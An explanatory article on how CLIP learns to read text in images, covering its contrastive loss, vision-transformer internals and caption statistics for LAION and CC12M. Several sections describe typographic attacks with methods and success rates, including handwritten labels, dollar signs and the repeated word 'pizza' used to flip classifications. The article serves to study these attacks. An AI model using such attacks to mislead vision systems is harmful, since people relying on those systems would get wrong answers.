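# Why CLIP Reads Text in Images, and How Its Reading Can Be Separated from Its Seeing

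## How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One takes in a picture and the other a piece of text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned images from the web until a picture and its caption produced similar outputs. Many larger systems, including the chat-style models LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL, now use CLIP or one of its close relatives to process images, as Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*.

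These models also respond to writing in pictures, though nobody designed them to. A word can affect the classification more than the object beside it, as when CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a paper label with that word on it. Explaining this requires knowing what the training rewarded and how the image network works.

### Two encoders and one space

Most image classifiers before CLIP learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled photographs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) wanted to learn from ordinary captions instead. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this network learned three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order. People describe the same picture in too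 many ways for the exact words to be predictable. The team then switched to the easier task of matching a batch of pictures with a batch of captions, which was four times more efficient than the baseline.

Each of the two networks is an encoder, which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The text encoder receives lower-cased text, cut into pieces from a vocabulary of about 49,000, with no information about the shapes of the letters. The image encoder receives only pixels. If a photographed stop sign and the typed word "stop" have similar embeddings partly because of the four letters on the sign, the image encoder must have learned that link from pixels.

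A final linear projection in each encoder brings both embeddings to the same length, so that they lie in one shared space. The measure of similarity there is the cosine of the angle between them. For a picture $I$ with embedding $M_{\text{image}}(I)$ and a text $t$ with embedding $M_{\text{text}}(t)$,

$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\,\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}.$$

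Researchers call this number the CLIP score of the pair. It can range from −1 to 1, but good matches score far below 1. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) reports averages of a little over 0.3 on a large set of web pictures and their captions.

### The contrastive loss

OpenAI trained on batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. Each training step compares every picture in the batch with every caption, which makes over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are correct. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, so that $x_i \cdot y_j$ is their cosine similarity. The quantity that training reduces is then

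$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right).$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right picture for caption $i$, out of all the pictures. Blind guessing would give a loss of $\log N$, about 10.4, and perfect matching would give a loss close to zero.

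The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The lower it is, the more of the probability goes to the best match. Radford and colleagues let training adjust $\tau$, starting from 0.07, which multiplies every similarity by about 14. They capped the multiplier at 100.

Under this formula, any feature of a picture that helps to pick out its caption lowers the loss. The feature need not be an object, and printed words can be very helpful. Suppose a batch contains forty photographs of running shoes. Recognising a shoe narrows the choice to forty captions, while the brand and model name on the side may narrow it to one. The loss also makes no allowance for near-duplicates. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) notes that contrastive training treats every other caption in the batch as unrelated to the picture, which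 is often untrue. Reading can therefore be very useful under this objective, but how useful it was in practice depends on how often web captions repeat the words in their pictures.

### Classifying without training on the classes

Once trained, the encoders can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained them on. This method, called zero-shot classification, puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the resulting sentences through the text encoder, and assigns the picture to the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the picture's. Some evaluations use several templates per class. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), for example, averages their embeddings. With zero-shot classification, Radford and colleagues matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known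 classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. The picture shows a mug on a table, and the candidate classes are "mug", "teapot" and "bowl". The similarities come out as 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19, so the answer is "mug". To turn them into probabilities, multiply each by 100 (the cap on the multiplier), raise $e$ to the result, and divide by the total:

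| Class name | Similarity | Probability | Similarity with a "teapot" sticker | Probability with the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.27 | 98.2% | 0.26 | 11.9% |
| teapot | 0.23 | 1.8% | 0.28 | 88.1% |
| bowl | 0.19 | 0.03% | 0.19 | 0.01% |

The last two columns show a hypothetical case in which someone sticks a label reading "teapot" on the mug. Two similarities change by a few hundredths, and the answer changes from "mug" to "teapot" with apparently high confidence. The picture is still nearly as similar to "a photo of a mug" as before.

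Two features of the procedure affect how to interpret almost any experiment that uses it. First, CLIP can choose only from the listed classes, so it cannot pick "a mug with a sticker on it" unless someone puts that on the list. Second, each similarity is a single number, so researchers cannot tell from it how much came from the object and how much from the writing. To separate the two, they have to change the picture, change the text or look inside the encoder.

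### Inside the image encoder

Most of the CLIP models that people study use a vision transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). In a name like ViT-L/14, the letter stands for the model's size (B for Base, L for Large, H for Huge) and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels.

The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture 224 pixels wide and high yields 256 patches in ViT-L/14 and 49 in ViT-B/32. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in ViT-L/14, and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out the same for every picture, and the encoder computes the picture's embedding from its final value. A word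 in the picture usually spans several patches, so the encoder has to combine information from them to recognise it.

Attention does the combining. Each layer of the transformer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information between positions. Let $z_i$ be the current vector at position $i$. The head computes a score for every pair of positions,

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(z_iW_Q)\cdot(z_jW_K)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

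where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the head's internal vectors. It converts the scores for position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and add up to 1. Then it forms the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij}\,z_jW_V$, with a third learned matrix $W_V$, and another matrix maps the result back to full length. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the information comes from, while $W_V$ determines what the head extracts there. If a head gives the class token large weights on patches that contain letters, it carries something about the writing straight into the picture's embedding.

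After the heads, each layer has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. ViT-B has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and ViT-L has 24 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 384.

No head or MLP block overwrites the vectors it receives. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector at a position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the embedding of a picture as a plain sum. Leaving aside a normalisation step that they treat separately,

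$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=P\,c_0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,a_l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,m_l,$$

where $c_0$ is the class token at the start, $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the projection into the shared space. The attention term splits further into one piece per head, and even one piece per head and patch.

This sum makes it practical to search for reading in particular parts of the network. Each term lies in the same space as the text embeddings, so a researcher can compare one head's output with the embedding of a sentence. A researcher can also ablate a term, which means replacing it with zero or with its average over many pictures, and see what changes. However, the sum includes only what each part adds directly to the class token. An early head may matter a great deal because later heads use its output, but that indirect influence appears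 in the later heads' terms.

Some of OpenAI's CLIP models use a ResNet instead, an older design that passes small learned filters (convolutions) over the picture and combines the results with a single attention layer at the end. The ResNet sets negative values to zero after each addition, so the outputs of its layers do not simply add up to the embedding, as Bu and Gandelsman (2025) explain in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*.

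### The models and what they learned from

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. Radford and colleagues report that they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article names from Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. Because OpenAI has kept the pairs private, outsiders cannot count how many captions repeat a word visible in the picture.

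OpenCLIP is an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, and its best-known models learned from public data that the non-profit LAION assembled. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, collected images and their alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is the description a web page supplies for when an image cannot be displayed, and much of it has little to do with the image. The team therefore used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to compute CLIP scores and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. For other languages, they used a multilingual version of the model and a cut-off of 0.26. This filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. The English part of what remained, LAION-2B, has 2.32 billion pairs.

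An OpenAI CLIP model filtered the training data for the OpenCLIP models, so pairs with higher CLIP scores were more likely to be included. If a picture scores higher when it contains words from its caption, the filter favoured such pictures, and Lin and colleagues did find many pictures in LAION-2B with their captions printed on them.

Cherti and colleagues trained OpenCLIP models on LAION data, using the same ViT designs as OpenAI and a very similar recipe. As the models were scaled up, OpenAI's improved more at zero-shot classification, while the OpenCLIP models improved more at finding the right picture for a caption. The main difference in the recipe was the batch size, and changing it moved results by only 0.2 to 0.5%, so they suspect the training data caused the gap. Training data is also the first explanation to check when an OpenAI model and an OpenCLIP model of the same design respond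 differently to writing in images, though the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

Other OpenCLIP models learned from DataComp-1B. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) gathered 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl and tested many ways of filtering them. The best filter, which again used a CLIP model, kept 1.4 billion pairs whose CLIP score was in the top 30% and whose picture resembled those in ImageNet. A ViT-L/14 trained on these pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for OpenAI's version, which was trained with the same amount of compute.

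Google's SigLIP models keep the two encoders but change the loss. Zhai and colleagues train the model to classify each combination of picture and caption separately as a match or not, instead of making captions compete within a batch. Their training pairs come from WebLI, a private Google collection. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained the successor on a version of WebLI with 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. They also added training tasks, including caption writing, which they adopted partly because earlier work had found that it improves text recognition. SigLIP models have no class token and use an attention layer at the end to pool the patches, so methods that adjust the class token cannot be applied to them unchanged.

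### Three senses of "reading"

To say that CLIP reads can mean three different things. Take the mug again, this time with a sticker that says "sofa".

*Detecting* text means registering that the picture contains writing, regardless of the words. The embedding might move towards "an object with a label on it", and it would move about as far if the word on the sticker were "lamp".

*Matching spelling* means linking the letters in a picture to the same letters in typed text. If the word "sofa" is written in a picture, the picture's embedding moves towards the text "sofa" and not towards "soda". An invented word like "florp" makes a cleaner test because it names no object that CLIP could have seen. Lin and colleagues use "text spotting" to mean detecting text and recognising its characters, which doesn't require knowing what a word refers to.

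*Grasping meaning* means linking the written word to the thing it names. For the written word "sofa", the image embedding moves towards photographs of sofas, or towards the word "couch", which is spelled differently. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP (2022)* examines whether information about a written word can be separated, within the image embedding, from the visual concept the word describes.

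Misclassifications are weak evidence for the third sense. Liu and colleagues describe a cat that the model labels "goose" once the word "Goose" appears in the picture, and they say that such text pulls the model towards lexical meaning. But the list of classes also contains the word "goose", so an encoder that matched letters without encoding what a goose looks like would make the same mistake.

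## The first signs that CLIP reads

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first noticing that it was learning to read. Radford and colleagues' paper introducing the model already included tests of this ability. Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh's OpenAI team, which included Radford, showed that a written word could make the model misclassify ordinary objects.

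### Benchmarks that need reading

Radford and colleagues used five sets of pictures in which the answer depends on written characters. Three test plain recognition. MNIST has single handwritten digits, SVHN has house numbers from street photographs, and IIIT5K has single words cropped from photographs. The other two require a judgement about what the words say. For Rendered SST-2, the team turned sentences from film reviews into pictures of black text on white, and the model has to sort the positive ones from the negative ones. Hateful Memes, a collection from Facebook, has pictures with writing across them, and the model has to identify the hateful ones.

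The team tested CLIP zero-shot and with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled pictures while the image encoder stays fixed. For each class, the probe computes a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. It doesn't use the text encoder, so it measures what the image encoder has extracted, whether or not that lines up with typed text.

| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP | For comparison |
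|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.4% | 99.2% | 92.5% for a linear classifier on raw pixels |
| SVHN, whole numbers | 51.0% | – | well below all published results |
| IIIT5K | 90.0% | – | 89.6% for a 2014 system built to read words |
| Hateful Memes | 63.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 for the best single model, which received the text in typed form |
| Rendered SST-2 | 67.9% | 80.5% | 80.0% for a simple classifier that received typed words |

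The Hateful Memes figures are the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50 on this measure and about 50% on Rendered SST-2.

CLIP read best when the text was digitally rendered and consisted mostly of words, and it read numbers badly. On SVHN it had trouble with repeated digits and with blurry, low-resolution pictures. On MNIST it did worse than one of the simplest classifiers in machine learning. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for pictures resembling MNIST digits and found almost none. The linear probe's 99.2% shows that the image encoder still separates the ten digits very well, but CLIP had mostly failed to learn which handwritten shape goes with which typed name.

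The film reviews are more interesting, because recognising letters isn't enough to sort them. The comparison classifier averages word vectors and ignores word order, so 80% is roughly what one can get from knowing which words occur in a sentence. The best language models of the time scored 97.5%. CLIP's image encoder therefore seems to have picked up something like the mix of words in a sentence, and little of its grammar. The lower zero-shot score may be better evidence that CLIP picks up meaning, because CLIP had to match a picture of a sentence with a typed phrase like "a positive review of a movie". Few reviewers write the word "positive", so matching letters alone would not get far above 50%.

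Radford and colleagues also ran linear probes on 56 other image models. On both Hateful Memes and Rendered SST-2, CLIP beat the best of those probes without any training on the task. Ordinary image models had not learned to read nearly as well.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Benchmark scores don't show how the image encoder represents a written word. Goh and colleagues looked inside the encoder, working mainly with RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet-based CLIP model. They examined the last convolutional layer, just before the final attention layer, where each neuron is one of 2,560 learned filters. A neuron's activation is high when the picture contains whatever its filter picks out.

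The team used several methods to find out what a given neuron responded to. They looked at the dataset pictures that activated it most. They generated new pictures by adjusting the pixels step by step to increase its activation, a technique called feature visualisation. They also rendered English words as images and checked which ones the neuron responded to most strongly.

The best-known result is neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron in its summary of the research. It responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Goh and colleagues report that the words "price" and "cheap" also activate their piggy-bank neuron. Neither shape nor spelling can explain this, since a china pig looks nothing like a row of dollar signs, and "$$$", "price" and "cheap" have hardly anything in common as strings. The likely reason is the contrastive loss. Piggy banks and price tags both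 appear on the web with captions about money, and training rewards the image encoder for giving similar embeddings to pictures with similar captions.

Other neurons follow the same pattern. One that responds to waste containers also responds to the written words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". A neuron for the colour yellow responds to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. The team found no case of the model linking a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, though the model could tell many of the scripts apart.

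Yet the same layer contains neurons that seem to track spelling. One responds to "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of single-letter edits needed to turn a string into "-ing". It still responds when the font size changes or the text is rotated. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help the model represent words it cannot fully read.

To see how these influences combine, the team compared whole words. For each word, they fed in an image of it, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average over images of 10,000 English words. All the word images share black letters on a white background, so before the subtraction, one pair of different words had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. After it, the nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo", "Playstation" and "Console", which are related in meaning, and also "Box" and "Lightbox", which only look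 similar. The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis".

A classic test of word vectors is whether they support simple arithmetic. Writing $V(w)$ for the activations that a word image of $w$ produces, the test asks whether

$$V(\text{King})-V(\text{Man})+V(\text{Woman})\approx V(\text{Queen}).$$

Goh and colleagues found that sums of this kind work in some cases if one first masks the neurons that track spelling, such as those that detect the "-ing" in "king". By 2021, then, there was evidence of both matching spelling and grasping meaning in the same layer of the same model. Selected neurons and a few lists of neighbours don't show clearly how much each contributes.

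### Attacks with pen and paper

When it became clear that CLIP was using writing to classify pictures, Radford proposed using writing to mislead it. Goh and colleagues put false labels on household objects, including a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP had correctly classified the bare apple as a Granny Smith, but with the label on, it chose "iPod" with near certainty. They also put dollar signs over a picture of a dog, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank.

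The second example is more telling because matching letters cannot explain it. Unlike "iPod", "$$$" is not a class name, and it does not resemble the words "piggy bank". The team had chosen it because it activated the finance neuron, so that neuron is a plausible link between the dollar signs and the wrong answer. Confirming this would require switching the neuron off and checking whether CLIP classifies the dog as a dog again.

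Earlier attacks on image classifiers usually needed a computer to calculate a pattern of pixels, or a printed patch, that would fool the network. This attack needed only a marker and a scrap of paper, with no access to the model. A handful of mislabelled objects proves that the attack can work, but not how often. Goh and colleagues called their physical examples a proof of concept and went on to measure the success rate.

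For this test, they digitally added text to 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, always in the same font and at the same eight positions. The classifier was a linear probe on RN50x4, which classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the text was added. An attack counted as a success if the model's top prediction was the target class, unless the model had already predicted that class for the clean photograph.

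They found their attack texts in two ways. For three of the target classes they looked through the neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular writing. For the other six (rifle, pizza, radio, iPod, shark and library) they searched all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked well as attacks. Four of the results were:

| Text added | Class aimed for | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
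|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most effective attacks had a success rate of 97%. In one example, the probe's top answer for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, followed by several other breeds. With "pizza" written on the picture eight times, the top answer became "pizza" at 83.7%, and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%.

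Covering part of a photograph can cause mistakes by itself, but it would not send hundreds of different photographs to the same class out of 1,000, so the content of the text must be responsible. The rates don't measure how often writing misleads CLIP in ordinary use. The team searched for texts that worked, so the rates describe some of the most effective words and not typical ones. Each picture carried eight copies of the text, while a real object might carry one label. The probe got about a quarter of the photographs wrong even without the text, so a success did not always mean that the text had overridden a correct answer. Later benchmarks use photographs of objects next to handwritten notes to get more realistic rates.

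These results are more informative about meaning because they come from a linear probe, which has no typed class names for the writing to match, only weights learned from labelled photographs. For "meow" to produce "Siamese cat", the word has to cause some of the same activations as photographs of Siamese cats. This doesn't prove that the model understands the word. Some photographs of waste containers probably have "trash" written on them, so the probe could have learned to use those letters directly. That is less likely for "meow", but the model could have learned to associate those letters with the look of a cat from captioned cat pictures on the web. Whether such an association counts as understanding depends on how well it holds up for other words and in other tests.

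*Pixels still beat text* (Fort, 2021) measured the opposite effect by adding a handwritten label with the *correct* class name to each test picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A label reading "BIRD" on a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a bird. Fort could then override the label and change the answer again, to "frog" for example, with small calculated changes to the pixels.

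### When the writing loses

Soon afterwards, Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried a wide range of hand-made examples and summed up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later". CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. It also classified an apple labelled "beetle" as a bee when "beetle" was not among the class names. They interpret this result as a match to the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, but "bee" is also the first three letters of "beetle", so we can't tell from this example whether the match was based on meaning or spelling.

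The failed attempts to mislead CLIP with written words are at least as useful as the successful ones, because together they suggest that size, clutter and colour all matter. The word "bike" in small letters on a Model T Ford lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer, while larger labels reading "mountain bike" and "oxcart" did change it. "Meat loaf" overrode an empty crossword puzzle, but it had to be much bigger to do so when other words filled the background. A garden spider with "Charlotte's Web" written on the picture was still classified as a garden spider, at 81% confidence. In one case black letters worked and red letters did not. With only one or two pictures per condition and no success rates, the size of each effect is unknown.

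Any competition between the word and the object has to take place in the image encoder, because the text encoder never receives the picture. The mechanism therefore cannot be the text transformer dominating the image network, which is how Noever and Noever also describe the outcome. Later studies looked for where in the image encoder the competition happens. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), for example, traces the influence of writing to particular attention heads.

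There was also an early dispute over whether the apple example shows a mistake. Rohin Shah (2021), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, objected to saying that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod, because the only options were single class names. The answer could not mention both the apple and the paper, even if the embedding contained both. The writer Gwern Branwen replied with demonstrations in which better-worded class descriptions greatly reduced the effect, and Shah took this as confirmation that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it. A more cautious reading is that the embedding still contained information about the apple despite the word. If it contains information about both the object and the writing, it may be possible to separate the two.

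## Counting repeated words in web captions

One simple explanation for why CLIP reads text in images is that many web captions repeat words printed in their pictures, and the contrastive loss rewards the encoders for using those words. A small calculation shows how large this reward can be. Several teams have counted how often captions in public datasets repeat such words.

### What a title is worth to the loss

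A batch might contain four book covers, each captioned with its (invented) title: "The Copper Lantern", "The Ninth Orchard", "Winter Ferry" and "Salt and Slate". If the image encoder registers only that each picture shows a book cover, every caption gets the same score for every picture. The right caption then has a probability of 1/4, and the loss is $\ln 4\approx 1.39$, no better than guessing.

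Now suppose the encoder picks up the titles, and the right one scores 5 units above each of the other three. The loss falls to

$$-\ln\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+3}\approx 0.02.$$

These scores are cosine similarities divided by the temperature. With the multiplier at its cap of 100, a lead of 5 units is a difference of only 0.05 in cosine similarity.

Partial reading also lowers the loss. An encoder that detects only whether the title contains "The" narrows four candidates to two, which reduces the loss to about $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training can therefore build up the ability to read in small steps. Reading can reduce the loss by more in a real batch, where hundreds of pictures may show the same type of object.

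An encoder could also identify a book by its cover art, but mainly if the book appeared in training. The same letters recur across titles, so an encoder that has learned them can match a new cover with its caption, even without knowing what a word in the title, such as "lantern", means.

Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, that a model can lower its loss on such pairs by spotting text instead of recognising objects. Cao, Zhang and colleagues at Apple (2023) provide some direct evidence in *Less is More*. They measured the loss of trained CLIP models on 100 ordinary batches and 100 batches of pictures without text, and it was clearly lower on the ordinary batches. Models trained without legible text had a lower loss on the text-free batches, which suggests that the first result wasn't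 simply due to vaguer captions on pictures without text. Vaguer captions should make those pictures harder for any CLIP model.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker (2024) planted artificial shortcuts in image-text data to test whether models trained contrastively would rely on them. Two methods meant to reduce this reliance were only partly successful.

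### The LAION-2B census

The largest count comes from Lin and colleagues, who examined LAION-2B, the English web pairs behind many OpenCLIP models. They ran a text-spotting model called DeepSolo on 1.985 billion images. For each image it returned the outlines of any areas with writing and the characters it recognised there. The team then split the caption and the recognised text into words and calculated

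$$\text{repeated-word rate}=\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C|},$$

where $C$ is the set of different words in the caption and $T$ the set of words found in the picture. One caption in the data is "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug". The first four words also appear in the picture, so the rate is 4/7, or 57%. Lin and colleagues use the term "parrot caption" for any caption with a rate above zero.

DeepSolo found text in 54.6% of the images. In 663.6 million images, a third of the total and 61% of those with text, at least one word exactly matched a word in the caption. Over the whole dataset, an average of 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the picture. Since two thirds of the captions share no words with the picture, the remaining third, the parrot captions, must repeat about 46% of their words on average. Most parrot captions share only a few words with the picture, but web captions are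 often short, and many of the short ones repeat nearly all their words from the picture.

Exact matching misses any word that DeepSolo misread, so the team counted again with fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. The share of repeated words doubled to 30.5%. But fuzzy matching can also pair different words that look alike, such as "horse" and "house". Lin and colleagues don't say how similar two words had to be to match, so the true share is probably between the two figures.

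Other errors also lower or raise the count. The published pseudocode splits text only at spaces, so "Vision:" would not match "Vision". DeepSolo also performed poorly on images containing more than about 100 words, which make up roughly 2% of the dataset. But a shared "the" or "of" is enough to make a parrot caption, although it hardly helps to pick out the right picture. All 663.6 million pairs have some overlap, but in some of them it would not be useful to CLIP.

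The paper's introduction gives a much higher figure, with over 90% of captions sharing at least one word with the text in the picture. Its table is the safer source. The table works out to only 61%, even when images without text are excluded, and a later passage also gives around 60%.

The team sorted the dataset into 100 groups by visual similarity, and every group contained some images with text. The groups with the most text included posters, book covers, advertisements, screenshots of television programmes and presentation slides. Larger words in an image were more likely than smaller ones to appear in its caption.

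Two other teams reached broadly similar results on LAION data with different rules. Radenovic's team at Meta AI looked through examples and found part of the caption in up to about 30% of the images. They also built an automatic filter that removed a pair if the text spotter was at least 80% confident and at least five of the characters it recognised matched the caption. The filter removed 32% of 642 million pairs. This is close to Lin's one third partly by luck, because the team had already removed captions that mentioned no action, to exclude product listings. For *T-MARS* (2023), the second team checked 500 pairs by hand and found text related to the caption in about 40%.

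*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) gives each of 39.1 million images from a later LAION release a text score between 0 and 1. About 92% of the images fall in the lowest of ten groups, where the average score is 0.01. The 92% is not comparable with the 54.6% in Lin's census, because the score seems to reflect how prominent the text is. Images in the middle groups mainly contain scribbles and tiny text, and only the top few groups have large, clear writing, so a photograph with a small label could score close to zero.

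### Erasing the words

To find out how much repeated words affect the CLIP score, Lin and colleagues erased them from the images by inpainting, which fills an area with colours from the pixels around it. They then recalculated the scores with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the model that had filtered LAION. Because inpainting can damage a picture even where there is no text, they also inpainted random areas as a control, using the outlines of text from other pictures.

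| Pictures from LAION-2B | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| With text, unchanged | 0.336 |
| With all text erased | 0.297 |
| With random areas erased instead | 0.326 |
| With only the words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| With random areas of that kind erased instead | 0.334 |
| Without any text to begin with | 0.322 |

Erasing all the text lowered the mean score by 0.038, and erasing random areas lowered it by 0.010. About three quarters of the drop therefore comes from losing the words.

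The test with shared words is even more convincing. Erasing the words that also appear in the caption lowered the score by 0.037, while the random control lowered it by only 0.002, so those words account for nearly all of the effect. With a multiplier of 100, the difference of 0.035 changes the odds of the right caption against a competitor by a factor of about 30, provided the competitor's score stays the same.

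These numbers may overstate the effect on web pictures in general, for two reasons. First, a label is often on the object that the caption names, so erasing it may damage the object more than the control does. Second, the sample contains only pairs that passed LAION's filter, so pairs that passed because of their text are overrepresented, and the average drop on unfiltered pairs is probably smaller.

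Lin and colleagues found that some pictures scored higher once their text was removed, and give the examples of a watermark and of a bag with "EMILY" written on it. Large text did not usually bring a higher score, and small text could dominate the score.

### A filter that can read

Schuhmann and colleagues used the same score to choose pairs for LAION-2B, with a cut-off of 0.28. Two photographs of mugs with equally accurate captions might each score 0.26 for the mug alone. If one mug has a slogan that its caption repeats, and this adds 0.035, that pair scores 0.295 and stays in the dataset, while the other is discarded.

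This creates a loop, because OpenCLIP models train on the remaining pairs, where reading the text in images helps more, and those models may then be used to filter new data. Filtering by CLIP score is common. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), who studied which groups of people it excludes in *Who's in and who's out?*, describe its use for LAION-400M, with a cut-off of 0.3, and for DataComp, where the cut-off for the top 30% was 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) see such filtering as a form of distillation, in which information from OpenAI's private data reaches the new dataset through CLIP's scores.

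Raising the cut-off is unlikely to help. Lin and colleagues erased the text from LAION images and grouped the pairs by how much their scores changed. The original scores averaged 0.319 for pairs whose score rose and 0.376 for pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3. This is partly because only a pair with a high score can lose that much, but a stricter filter would still keep the pairs that depend most on text.

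Dataset builders have noticed the problem. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) warns that text shared by an image and its caption can produce a very high CLIP score even when that text doesn't reflect what the picture shows. It proposes scoring the mirror image of each picture, because flipping makes the words much harder for CLIP to recognise but leaves the meaning of the scene intact.

It is still unclear how much the loop increases the share of parrot captions. Pictures with text still scored 0.297 on average after Lin and colleagues erased the writing, and that is above LAION's cut-off. Text would therefore mainly affect whether the filter keeps pairs close to the cut-off. Measuring the effect would require counting repeated words in the same pool before and after filtering, but Lin's census covers only the filtered data.

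### Captions that CLIP did not select

The loop began with OpenAI's model, which could already read when it was used to filter LAION, so it cannot have learned to read from LAION's captions. OpenAI has said that digitally rendered text is common in the model's own training data. That data is private, so the best substitute is other web data that no CLIP model has filtered.

CC12M is one such dataset. Its creators selected about 12 million image-caption pairs from the web using fixed rules instead of a CLIP score. Lin and colleagues ran their census on CC12M and on MMC4, a dataset of web documents with images. MMC4's creators used CLIP to match each image to a passage in its document.

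| Dataset | Images counted | Images with text | Repeated caption words, exact | Repeated caption words, fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 1,985 million | 54.6% | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| CC12M | 9.2 million | 37.1% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| MMC4 | 527 million | 50.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

Captions in CC12M also repeat words from their pictures, so this repetition occurs even without a CLIP filter. CC12M's exact rate is less than half of LAION's, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter because CC12M's rules also shaped its captions.

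Lin and colleagues attribute the low rate in MMC4 to its much longer texts. The MMC4 figures need some caution, though. The same table gives an exact rate of 15.7% for images with text. Since these are half of all images, one would expect an overall rate of nearly 8%, not 2.9%, unless their texts are much shorter than those of the other images.

The team also repeated the text-removal test on CC12M, where the mean score fell only from 0.302 to 0.291. They conclude that CC12M is not significantly biased towards parrot captions. But this average includes the images without text, which inpainting left unchanged. If the whole drop came from the 37% with text, those images lost about 0.029 each, not far below the 0.038 in LAION-2B. Neither figure is adjusted for the damage that inpainting itself does. CLIP's scores therefore seem to depend on text in CC12M too, although a smaller share of its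 images contains any.

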